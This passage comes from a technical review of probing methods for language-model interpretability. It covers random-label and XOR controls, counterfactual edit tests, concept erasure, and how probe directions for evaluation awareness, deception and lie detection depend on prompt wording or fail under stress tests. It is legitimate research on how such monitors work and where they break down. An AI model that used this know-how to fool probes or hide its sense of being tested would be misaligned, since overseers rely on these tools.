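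*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* follows the original design more closely. For properties of two- or three-token sequences, it assigns one random label to each distinct pair or triple. It also applies the control to the share of the training gradient that falls within a concept's subspace, to remove the part that would also appear with arbitrary labels.

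None of these versions tests whether a direction also encodes other concepts, because random labels are uncorrelated with those concepts as well as with the target.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would follow its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the user's request when the two conflicted. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, and shuffling the labels reduced this to between 0.494 and 0.498, an excellent result on the random-label test. But a classifier that saw no activations scored 0.80 using only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had asked for what. A probe could therefore achieve most of the improvement from chance to 0.97 just by recognising the kind of conflict.

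### Arbitrary concepts and the exclusive-or

Another check keeps real labels but uses a concept that the model has no apparent reason to track, such as the exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features, which is true when exactly one of the features is true. For example, if statements begin with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and may or may not contain "not", the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" is true for Alice statements without "not" and Bob statements with it.

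Geometry gives no free reading of XOR either. If the activation held only the two features a and b, the four combinations would form a square with the XOR cases at opposite corners, and no straight line separates opposite corners. The best a linear probe can do is get three corners right, for an accuracy of 75%, by reading "a or b". A third number changes this, since

XOR = a + b − 2(a AND b).

If the model stores "a AND b" along its own direction, XOR becomes perfectly readable.

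*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of toy networks, recounts Marks's 2024 observation that language models commonly have readable XOR directions. Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on true and false statements about the locations of cities, with names in front and negations, and probed the activations at the final full stop. Linear probes decoded the XOR of the name and the negation almost perfectly on held-out statements, and did the same for other arbitrary pairs. After Marks shuffled the weights within the model, the probe for the XOR of the name and the negation no longer beat the 75% accuracy of predicting "a or b", so the effect depends on what the model learned in training.

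Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. Another researcher paired the names with the sentiment of 100,000 Amazon reviews in a different, unpublished model. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75% in any layer. A probe that detected only "a or b" would do as well, though the researcher had low confidence in the result. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, XOR probes passed 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

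In the XOR test in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, while a quadratic probe (one that can multiply its inputs together) scored 1.000. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, XOR again required a quadratic probe, and the corresponding function of three features required a cubic one. However, the Pythia test considers only what a probe can compute from the scores for the separate features. It would not count a separate XOR direction elsewhere in the activation, so the result does not contradict Marks's observation.

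If XOR directions are common, it is puzzling that probes work on new kinds of text at all. Suppose a is whether a text is positive, b is whether it is about football, and no training text is about football. Then a and a XOR b have identical labels in training, so a difference-of-means probe picks up both directions. On football texts the two labels are opposite. If the classes are 1 apart along the sentiment direction and s apart along a perpendicular XOR direction, the probe separates positive from negative texts by 1 + s² in training and by 1 − s² on football texts. At s = 1 the probe fails completely on football texts, but at s = 0.3 the separation only drops from 1.09 to 0.91, which few people would notice.

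Real probes seem to fall in between. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but that probes trained without negation transferred less well to negated statements. The XOR of name and negation appeared only in minor directions of variation, which corresponds to a small s.

*Compressed Computation* offers a mechanism based on a toy network that learns to compute the AND of pairs of inputs. The neurons that compute AND make other logical combinations readable as a by-product. Reading XOR from them takes larger weights than reading a single input (the squared weights sum to about 267 for XOR and 46 for the input), so a penalty on large weights makes a probe favour the simpler feature. This fits the evidence from LLaMA, but a toy network can't establish that large models work the same way.

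The dispute makes a high decodability score less useful as evidence in selectivity research. If a probe can detect with near-perfect accuracy that a text contains "Alice" or "not", but not both, then near-perfect accuracy for deception does not show that the model has a deception feature, let alone that it uses one. A sensible baseline is the same probe's accuracy on a few arbitrary combinations of features in the same texts. The dispute also means that an attribute can affect a direction even if it never varied in the training data, so removing its correlation with the target is not always enough.

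### Rewording the prompts

Many current probe directions come from contrasting two sets of prompts, without training a classifier. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how much such a direction depends on the prompts' wording, using the concept of evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. The usual direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Researchers then score it on other texts and compare the scores of small and large models.

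Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text inside them was identical byte for byte. For each pair and each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, measured on 400 texts labelled "testing" or "deployment".

The correlation between score and model size (on a log scale) ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A single announcement, of a trial under human oversight, produced nearly the whole range depending on what it was contrasted with. The correlation was +0.94 when the contrast was an agent halfway through a job, −0.02 when it was a production service answering an app, and −0.82 when it was a private everyday chat. Two published studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls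 with size, and both of their correlations lie within this range.

A correlation over four models can easily be noise. Under pure noise, all six announcements would produce both signs 83% of the time, so the sign changes alone do not show that the wording is responsible. But when Noël computed the slopes separately on two halves of the scoring texts, they correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correction for the smaller samples, so the slope depends largely on the wording. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also produced both signs.

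The directions also depended heavily on the framing and hardly at all on the task text. Across ten models, two directions had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of framings but different task texts, and 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees) when they came from different pairs. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, while 40% was specific to the announcement and 32% to the description of ordinary use. This is expected algebraically, because a difference of means includes at full strength anything that consistently distinguishes the two wordings, such as formality, length or talk of supervisors.

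Noël then divided up the variance in the scores. Differences between models accounted for 0.8%. The reliability of a comparison with k framings and n blocks of scoring texts is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn),

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf measures how far different framings rank the models differently, σ²_mi does the same for texts, and σ²_res is the remainder. With one framing and one block the result is 0.018, on a scale where 0.80 is a conventional target. Unlimited texts raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings raise it to 0.541, because the framing term is 13 times the text term. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

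Details that papers leave out mattered even more. The published description did not specify which layers to include in the maximum, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to cut long prompts, or how to encode line breaks. Noël built 12 versions that all fit the description. In an analysis that included them, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point in the project, changing only how line breaks were encoded reversed the sign of a main result.

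Noël's last check used a direction without content. One of the two published studies had built its direction by averaging the differences between two versions of each of 204 questions. Noël flipped the signs of these differences at random before averaging them, which destroys the meaning and keeps everything else, and scored the result in the same way. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, these control directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Both cases above 100% were for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the controls scored 0.220 and 0.203 and the published score was 0.190.

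A meaningless direction can score this well because the scoring texts are easy to tell apart. The "testing" texts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" texts are real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. If two classes differ along many directions, a random direction captures part of the difference. Its expected squared separation is roughly |δ|²/tr(Σ), where δ is the difference between the class means and tr(Σ) is the total variance within the classes. For these data the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the measured value was 0.599. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the AUROC further, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for directions of this kind.

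Noël's percentages will not carry over to other settings. The main analysis rests on four models, and the reliability of a single framing varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. One person also chose the 36 pairs, and a less varied set would have produced less variance. Some published findings held up. In one of the two studies, correcting for the choice of the best layer only reduced the correlation with size from 0.60 to 0.56, though Noël could not run the content-free control on it. The study shows that one pair of prompts is too little to measure whether models have a sense of being tested, not that they lack one. Researchers commonly use the same method for refusal and truthfulness.

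### Fitting the same data in different ways

Even with fixed texts and labels, the direction depends on the fitting method. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted theirs by difference of means, by the covariance-adjusted difference (the Fisher discriminant) and by logistic regression. The average absolute cosines between the results, over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, were:

| Pair of methods | Cosine |
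|---|---|
| Difference of means and covariance-adjusted | 0.022 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 |
| Covariance-adjusted and logistic regression | 0.296 |

Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. By this measure, the difference of means and its covariance-adjusted version are almost unrelated. Yet Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that all three methods separate the classes, with best balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92 in the order listed above. The 0.81 for the difference of means is weaker evidence than the others because it is only one point above the classifier that was given no activations. The ordering of the cosines was the same in two other models.

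The methods may have found the same concept even when the cosines are low. The covariance adjustment magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, and with thousands of dimensions, these directions can dominate the weights while having little effect on the scores.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern across two collections of social media posts. Probes for rhetorical questions trained on one collection transferred to the other, but probes that transferred well did not always have similar directions. The paper interprets this as a sign that models encode rhetorical questions in several context-dependent ways. That may be right, but cosine similarities between the directions can't establish it, because different methods applied to the same texts and labels produce directions that differ even more than one might expect from different data.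 A direct comparison would score both probes on the same new texts and check whether they make the same mistakes.

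## Tests that change one attribute of the input text

Two probes that make the same mistakes on new texts may both be tracking the wrong attribute. A more direct test of readout selectivity is to change a nuisance attribute of the text, keep the target attribute fixed, and measure how much the probe's score changes.

### One restaurant review

This test needs pairs of texts that differ in a single attribute. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a large collection of such pairs, *CEBaB*. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambience or noise) had been different, which gave 15,089 texts including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text for every aspect.

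One of their illustrations is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In the version with bad food, the lobster is terrible and the waiter is still rude. Suppose a probe for service sentiment gives an average score of 2 to reviews that praise the service and −2 to reviews that complain about it. (The scores in this example are invented.) The probe gives the original review −0.8 and the edited one −3.2. The service is equally bad in both, but the score has fallen by 2.4, which is 60% of the gap between the two averages.

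Two further edits help interpret this number. Replacing "waiter" with "server" changes neither food nor service, so it shows how much rewording alone changes the score. Making the waiter friendly should raise the score by about 4. If it does, the probe responds fully to service, and the problem is that it also responds to food.

### Measures of nuisance sensitivity

Klein turned this into a set of measures. In the restaurant example, the target T is again praise for the service, and the nuisance N is praise for the food.

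- Leakage is ½ Σₜ |AUROC(s → N | T = t) − 0.5|, or how well the score s predicts N with T held fixed. It runs from 0 to 0.5 and needs labels for N but no edits.
- Conflict accuracy is the AUROC for T on examples where T and N disagree, such as good food with bad service.
- The counterfactual shift, CF_N, is the average change in score when an edit flips only N, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. The gap comes from data in which T and N are independent. The shift is positive if the score moves towards the target value that accompanied the new value of N in training.

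In the restaurant example, the shift is 0.6. For the earlier score T + aN, the shift is a, while leakage is at its maximum for any positive a. With real scores, leakage grows with a because the scores are noisy, but the shift is easier to interpret.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, so Klein reports the average absolute change as well.

### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivity

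Klein applied these measures in four settings.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edited pairs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 210 | 41% |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

Crowdworkers wrote the restaurant edits. A language model made the others, swapping names and pronouns in the biographies and making small replacements in the Amazon reviews, such as "fails" for "doesn't work" or "I would recommend" for "Would recommend". Two language models then judged each pair without being told which text was edited or what should have changed. Klein kept a pair only if both judged that the target was the same, the nuisance had changed, nothing else important had changed and the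 text still read well. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the change in the nuisance, and the strength of the opinion also had to stay the same. Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

Klein fitted the probes to activations averaged over all tokens, at seven depths in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each depth had a difference of means, five logistic regressions with different penalties and four versions of partial least squares (another linear method), for a total of 70 probes per setting and model. The training sets had three levels of correlation between target and nuisance. At 0.9, 90% of the reviews that praised the service also praised the food, and 90% of those that complained about the service also complained about the food. At 0.5, the two opinions were independent.

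With a training correlation of 0.9, the best service probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it (within 0.01). Changing only the food sentiment shifted their scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the class gap. On Gemma the range was 0.25 to 0.63. In the biographies, nearly every probe had an AUROC close to 1, yet swapping the gender shifted the equivalent probes' scores on Qwen by 0.09 to 0.42. The negation edits shifted the equivalent probes' scores by at most 0.12.

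Results on the conflict cells were similar. Among the service probes within 0.01 of the best on Qwen, conflict accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, so the worst of them did slightly worse than chance when food and service disagreed. Another test used toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The most accurate toxicity probes scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the conflict cells, so they usually ranked a harmless comment about one of these groups above a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

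Accuracy was also a poor guide to which probe was less sensitive. Among probes within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between AUROC and counterfactual shift ranged from −0.61 for service probes on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for probes on biographies, both on Gemma. More accurate probes therefore tended to be less sensitive on the reviews but more sensitive on the biographies, and a researcher without nuisance labels can't know which case applies. These correlations are descriptive, since many of the probes are variants of the same method and are not independent.

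A strong response to the target attribute does not show that a probe is selective. Across the training conditions, edits to the service moved every near-best service probe by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as they should, but edits to the food moved the same probes by anywhere from −0.10 to 0.89.

### Correlated training data

The sensitivity came mainly from the training set. The table gives the range of counterfactual shifts on Qwen for all probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best.

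| Nuisance | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| First person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The highest AUROC for service rose from 0.924 in the first column to 0.966 in the last. Klein measured both values on test data where food and service sentiment have the same correlation as in the training data, so food sentiment helps to predict service sentiment. A researcher who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the probes had improved.

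The highest correlation is not far-fetched. In the original biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

The Amazon reviews separate the effect of the training set from that of language in general. Negation naturally occurs more often with negative sentiment, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording appears in about two-thirds of both. When Klein imposed the same correlation of 0.9 on both attributes, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If probes picked up whatever naturally accompanies the target, negation should have produced the larger shift.

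Balancing the training data did not fully remove the effect of changing the food. For the restaurant reviews on Qwen, the median signed shift fell to 0.07, but the median absolute shift was still 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits. Changing the food therefore still moved a typical review's score by a quarter of the class gap, up or down. Some of this shift may come from the size of the edits, since the crowdworkers' edits changed more words than the placebo edits did.

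Klein traces part of the remaining sensitivity to geometry. The directions for service and for food (measured among reviews with the same service label) had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. The theory section's formula for the difference of means, u + dv with d = p₁ − p₀, shows how this combines with correlated data. If the target vector u and the nuisance vector v have length 1 and cosine c, flipping N changes the score by c + d, and the class gap is 1 + cd, so

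CF_N = (c + d)/(1 + cd).

With perpendicular vectors and a training correlation of 0.9, d and the shift are both 0.8. With balanced data, d is 0 and the shift equals the cosine. Klein's simulations with artificial activations came close to these values for all the standard methods. The shift reached about 0.75 in the first case. In the second, it grew by 0.83 to 0.87 as the overlap increased, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

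Logistic probes can partly cancel the food vector. On the balanced restaurant data, the probes Klein picked by AUROC on the development set had shifts of 0.13 on Qwen and about zero on Gemma.

Lie detectors provide a more practical case of correlated training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested truth probes on answers a model gave while playing a persona that contradicts the facts. Most earlier probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, but two built from minimal pairs of contrasting prompts failed. In one version of the data, the true answers tended to be less likely and to disobey the instructions. A new probe, trained partly on examples where truth and instructions conflicted, scored 0.976 there, by far the best result.

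### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Because balanced data are not always available, Klein tried choosing among the probes trained at 0.9 by their conflict accuracy on development data. This selection requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. The last column adds logistic probes fitted after removing the directions along which the nuisance classes differ.

| Nuisance (Qwen) | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict accuracy | With nuisance removal |
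|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Choosing the probe by conflict accuracy lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012, and by 0.007 with the additional probes. This is a worthwhile tradeoff, though a food shift of 0.34 is still large. Choosing the probe with the least leakage was less reliable, and for negation it led to a more sensitive probe than choosing by AUROC.

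### How far to trust the edits

An edit meant to change one attribute of a text almost always changes others too. One crowdworker, asked to make a "HOTEL restaurant" noisy, called it "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the mention of the hotel. Language models make unintended changes too. *RATE* (2024) had a model rewrite texts to reverse their sentiment and then rewrite them back. If the rewrites had changed only the sentiment, the scores from a reward model (a network that rates text) should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not.

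Placebos are needed because models react to any rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be chance. When they added a paraphrase baseline to an earlier study of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The same method did find a clear gender bias in occupation classification. These results are about a model's answers, but a probe's score has the same problem. Yang and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the real edit by the share of tokens changed. Klein's placebos changed the scores little (a median of 0.01 to 0.06), but those for the restaurant reviews were not matched in size to the real edits.

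Klein's judges are a reasonable but imperfect filter. In a check against the crowdworkers' labels, 94% of the pairs that both judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs, but the judges also rejected half of the correct ones. In a separate check, two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, such as one that changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary". The food result depends on only 86 accepted pairs. Without the filter, the near-best probes on Qwen shifted by 0.61 to 1.15 instead of 0.46 to 0.89, though the ranking of the probes was much the same.

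A more basic limit is that the test covers only the nuisance attributes the researcher chose to test. A probe for service quality that passes when the food comments are edited could still depend on the length of the review. Editing the text also shows only which attributes affect the probe's score, not whether the model uses the probe's direction to compute its output.

### Probes trained on their own false positives

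A related experiment with images avoids the need to name the nuisance. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object:

1. Train a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on other images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as positive.
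3. Train a second probe with these false positives as its positive class.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain the object.

The second probe was trained without any positive examples, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The mean cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object, such as pasture around horses.

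The selection step weakens this conclusion. False positives are by definition images that score high on the first probe, so a second probe trained on them will tend to recover the first direction. This would happen to some extent even if the first probe had found the concept itself and its mistakes were only noise.

Their test with new backgrounds is more convincing. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the object, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for the difference-of-means probes. Guessing gives 50%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the composite images look unnatural. More training data made the classifiers more accurate but hardly helped the difference of means, because a few counterexamples barely change an average. No one has shown that these figures hold for language models.

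### Comparing ways to find a concept's subspace

A concept with many values, such as profession, is usually represented by several directions, which together span a subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways to estimate such a subspace. They ran BERT, an older text model, on biographies of people in 28 professions, and trained new probes on the part of each activation inside the subspace and on the part outside it. The table gives these probes' accuracy in percent.

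| Method | Profession, inside | Profession, outside | Gender, inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 86.5 |
| Linear discriminant | 76.0 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| Class means | 72.2 | 29.8 | 99.2 |
| Covariance with the labels | 72.0 | 30.0 | 99.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 73.4 |
| Guessing the most common label | 30.0 | 30.0 | 53.5 |

A probe can read the profession about equally well from all five subspaces, but how well it can read gender varies greatly. It reads gender almost perfectly from the subspace of class means and much less accurately from the one found by LEACE, a method designed for deleting concepts. Whether the profession subspace counts as entangled with gender therefore depends heavily on the method used to find it. The second column shows that a probe still reads the profession with 63.8% accuracy outside the logistic subspace, so the model holds the information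 in more than one place and the subspace found is only one of several possible ones.

Naowarat and colleagues did not hold the profession fixed when they tested for gender. Since most surgeons in these biographies are men and most nurses are women, a subspace that represented only the profession would still predict gender better than guessing. Some of the 73.4% must come from this correlation, so the last column overstates the entanglement, but the correlation can't explain the difference between 73.4% and 99.2%.

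The size of a subspace also affects whether other concepts can be read from it. Gender needs only one direction, and profession can be predicted from that direction no better than by guessing, even though gender can be predicted from every profession subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model, a subspace for the speaker's identity was widened from 40 to 700 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy on speakers rose from 61% to 79%, but accuracy on speech sounds, the off-target concept, rose from 11% to 86%.

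### Predicting the activation from the concepts

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the activation from several sets of features at once, whereas most probes predict features from the activation. To measure what one set contributes, they refit the regression without it and see how much the unexplained share of the activation's variance grows. If the set adds nothing to the others, that share stays the same, however easy the set is to decode.

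This regression separates correlated concepts, unlike an ordinary probe. If an activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, regressing it on T and N together recovers u and v separately, as long as T and N don't always agree. The difference of means between T = 1 and T = 0 would return u + dv, where d is the difference in the mean of N between the two groups. Shen and colleagues compare the variance explained and don't use the coefficients as directions, though they could be used that way.

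In wav2vec2, another speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet leaving out the speaker's identity affected the encoding probe less than leaving out the speech sounds. After further training on speaker identification, the top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker, although an ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from them.

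Grammatical information seems to be readable from BERT not only because particular words tend to have particular roles. Leaving the grammatical features out of the regression increased the unexplained variance even when the word vectors stayed in. But the grammatical features included the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the increase may have little to do with grammar.

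A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of words in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. Comparing the same feature across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within one model. The regression is observational, so a feature that explains much of an activation may still have no effect on the model's output.

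## Tests that delete a direction

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers delete it from the activations while the model runs and look for changes in the output. They do this because, as Belinkov explains, the probe is trained separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Projection

For a direction w of length 1, the deletion is

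h' = h − (h · w)w.

The number h · w is how far the activation h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that component. With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h · w is 2 and h' is (0.8, −0.6). After the edit, every activation scores zero on w, so the probe gives the same answer for every text. The part of the activation at right angles to w does not change. The researcher passes h' to the next layer, lets the model finish and compares its output with the original output.

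If deleting a direction worsens only the behaviour that depends on the target concept, researchers call the direction causally selective. If nothing gets worse, they often conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the target concept, and the first also assumes that it removed nothing else.

Both assumptions fail in the two-number example from the theory section, where x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n and the probe (1, −1) recovers y exactly. Let y be sentiment and n formality. Deleting the probe's direction turns (y + n, n) into (n + y/2, n + y/2). The first number keeps half of its sentiment signal, and the second, which held only formality, now contains sentiment too.

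### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

A concept often stays readable along other directions after one deletion. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their algorithm is iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Delete the classifier's direction (or directions, if the concept has more than two values).
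3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

The deleted directions are perpendicular to each other, so the steps combine into one projection. If the loop reaches its stopping point, linear classifiers trained in the same way can no longer predict the concept from these data. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the deletions and 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

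The guarantee also holds only over the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could be unreadable across all professions combined but still readable among nurses. In their experiments on fair classification, they trained each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class, such as a single profession.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the loop with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. The average of a linear score over a class is the score of the class's average activation. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, spreading the scores around that average cannot lower the expected loss. A linear predictor therefore does no better than it would if every activation were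 replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the replaced activations are all identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

So an eraser only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible mean squared change. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that covaries with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the algebra reduces to

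h' = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where μ is the overall mean, Δμ the difference of class means and Σ the covariance of all activations. LEACE thus measures the concept with the Fisher discriminant and subtracts it along the difference of means. These are the filter and the pattern of the theory section.

In the two-number example, with y and n uncorrelated and averaging zero, the methods give different results:

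| Deletion | What (y + n, n) becomes |
|---|---|
| Probe's direction, (1, −1) | (n + y/2, n + y/2) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | (0, n) |
| LEACE | (n, n) |

After INLP's first round, the data lie on a line from which sentiment can still be partly read, so the second round deletes that line, which also removes formality. LEACE removes only sentiment. The third row is a method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). In the same word-vector setting, a single projection of this kind protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

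Even LEACE's guarantee does not extend to AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can have the same average for both classes and still be informative by that measure. Suppose all negative texts score 0, while three quarters of the positive ones score −1 and the rest score 3. Both averages are 0, but a random positive text outranks a random negative one only 25% of the time. That is as informative as 75%, since the score can be reversed.

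### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned INLP into a test of what a model uses. They erased a grammatical property from the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

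| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

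Probes easily detect the two phrase boundaries, but erasing them does not harm the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was about 0.09.

Erasing grammatical relations (first row) led to a loss of 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions led to a loss of 82, so little of the damage can be attributed to grammar. The result is much stronger for coarse parts of speech, where erasure lost 32 points and the random control lost 4 or 5.

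As a second control, to test selectivity, Elazar and colleagues attached the true label to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. If the erasure had removed only the label's information, this should restore accuracy. Accuracy returned to between 92.7% and 97.3% for five of the properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. The retraining complicates the comparison, since it raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure. Even if accuracy recovers when the label is supplied, the erasure may have removed other information that the model could do without.

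### Damage to correlated concepts

INLP assumes that a classifier trained to predict a concept relies on that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly.

Suppose the first number of an activation encodes gender and the second encodes profession. The training examples for one gender lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those for the other at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number separates the genders perfectly, and the nearest example is 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally is just as accurate, and its nearest example is 1.41 away. Training that maximises this margin, as unpenalised logistic regression tends to do, produces the second probe, even though using profession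 doesn't improve its accuracy.

Deleting that probe's direction replaces the profession number with (profession − gender)/2. Two people who both had a profession value of 1, but had gender values of 1 and −3, now have profession values of 0 and 2. A profession classifier that used to ignore gender now depends on it. Gender is also still readable, and one more round of INLP deletes the only direction left.

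Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if a correlated feature separates the classes among the examples nearest the boundary, the widest-margin probe uses that feature. INLP's first step then mixes the two concepts or deletes the wrong one, and no later step can undo this. With enough steps, INLP can reduce the whole activation to zero.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text with classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept, by giving them only examples that had the same value of it. Erasing the concept should therefore not have reduced their accuracy. In one task, the classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. In two Twitter tasks, where the concept was the tweet author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60% with correlated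 data. Under amnesic probing, these drops would count as evidence that the classifiers had used negation, gender or race.

Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, when the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the text moved its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

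Correlated data also cause problems for LEACE, even though it trains no classifier. If profession correlates with gender, a profession score has different averages for men and women. Perfectly erasing gender makes the two groups' averages equal on every linear score, so it has to change the profession score. SPLINCE, a newer method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, still meets the linear guarantee but preserves the covariance between the activations and one chosen task label. It can protect only the concept the researcher names. Balancing the data before fitting the eraser addresses the correlation more directly.

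### Completeness and selectivity

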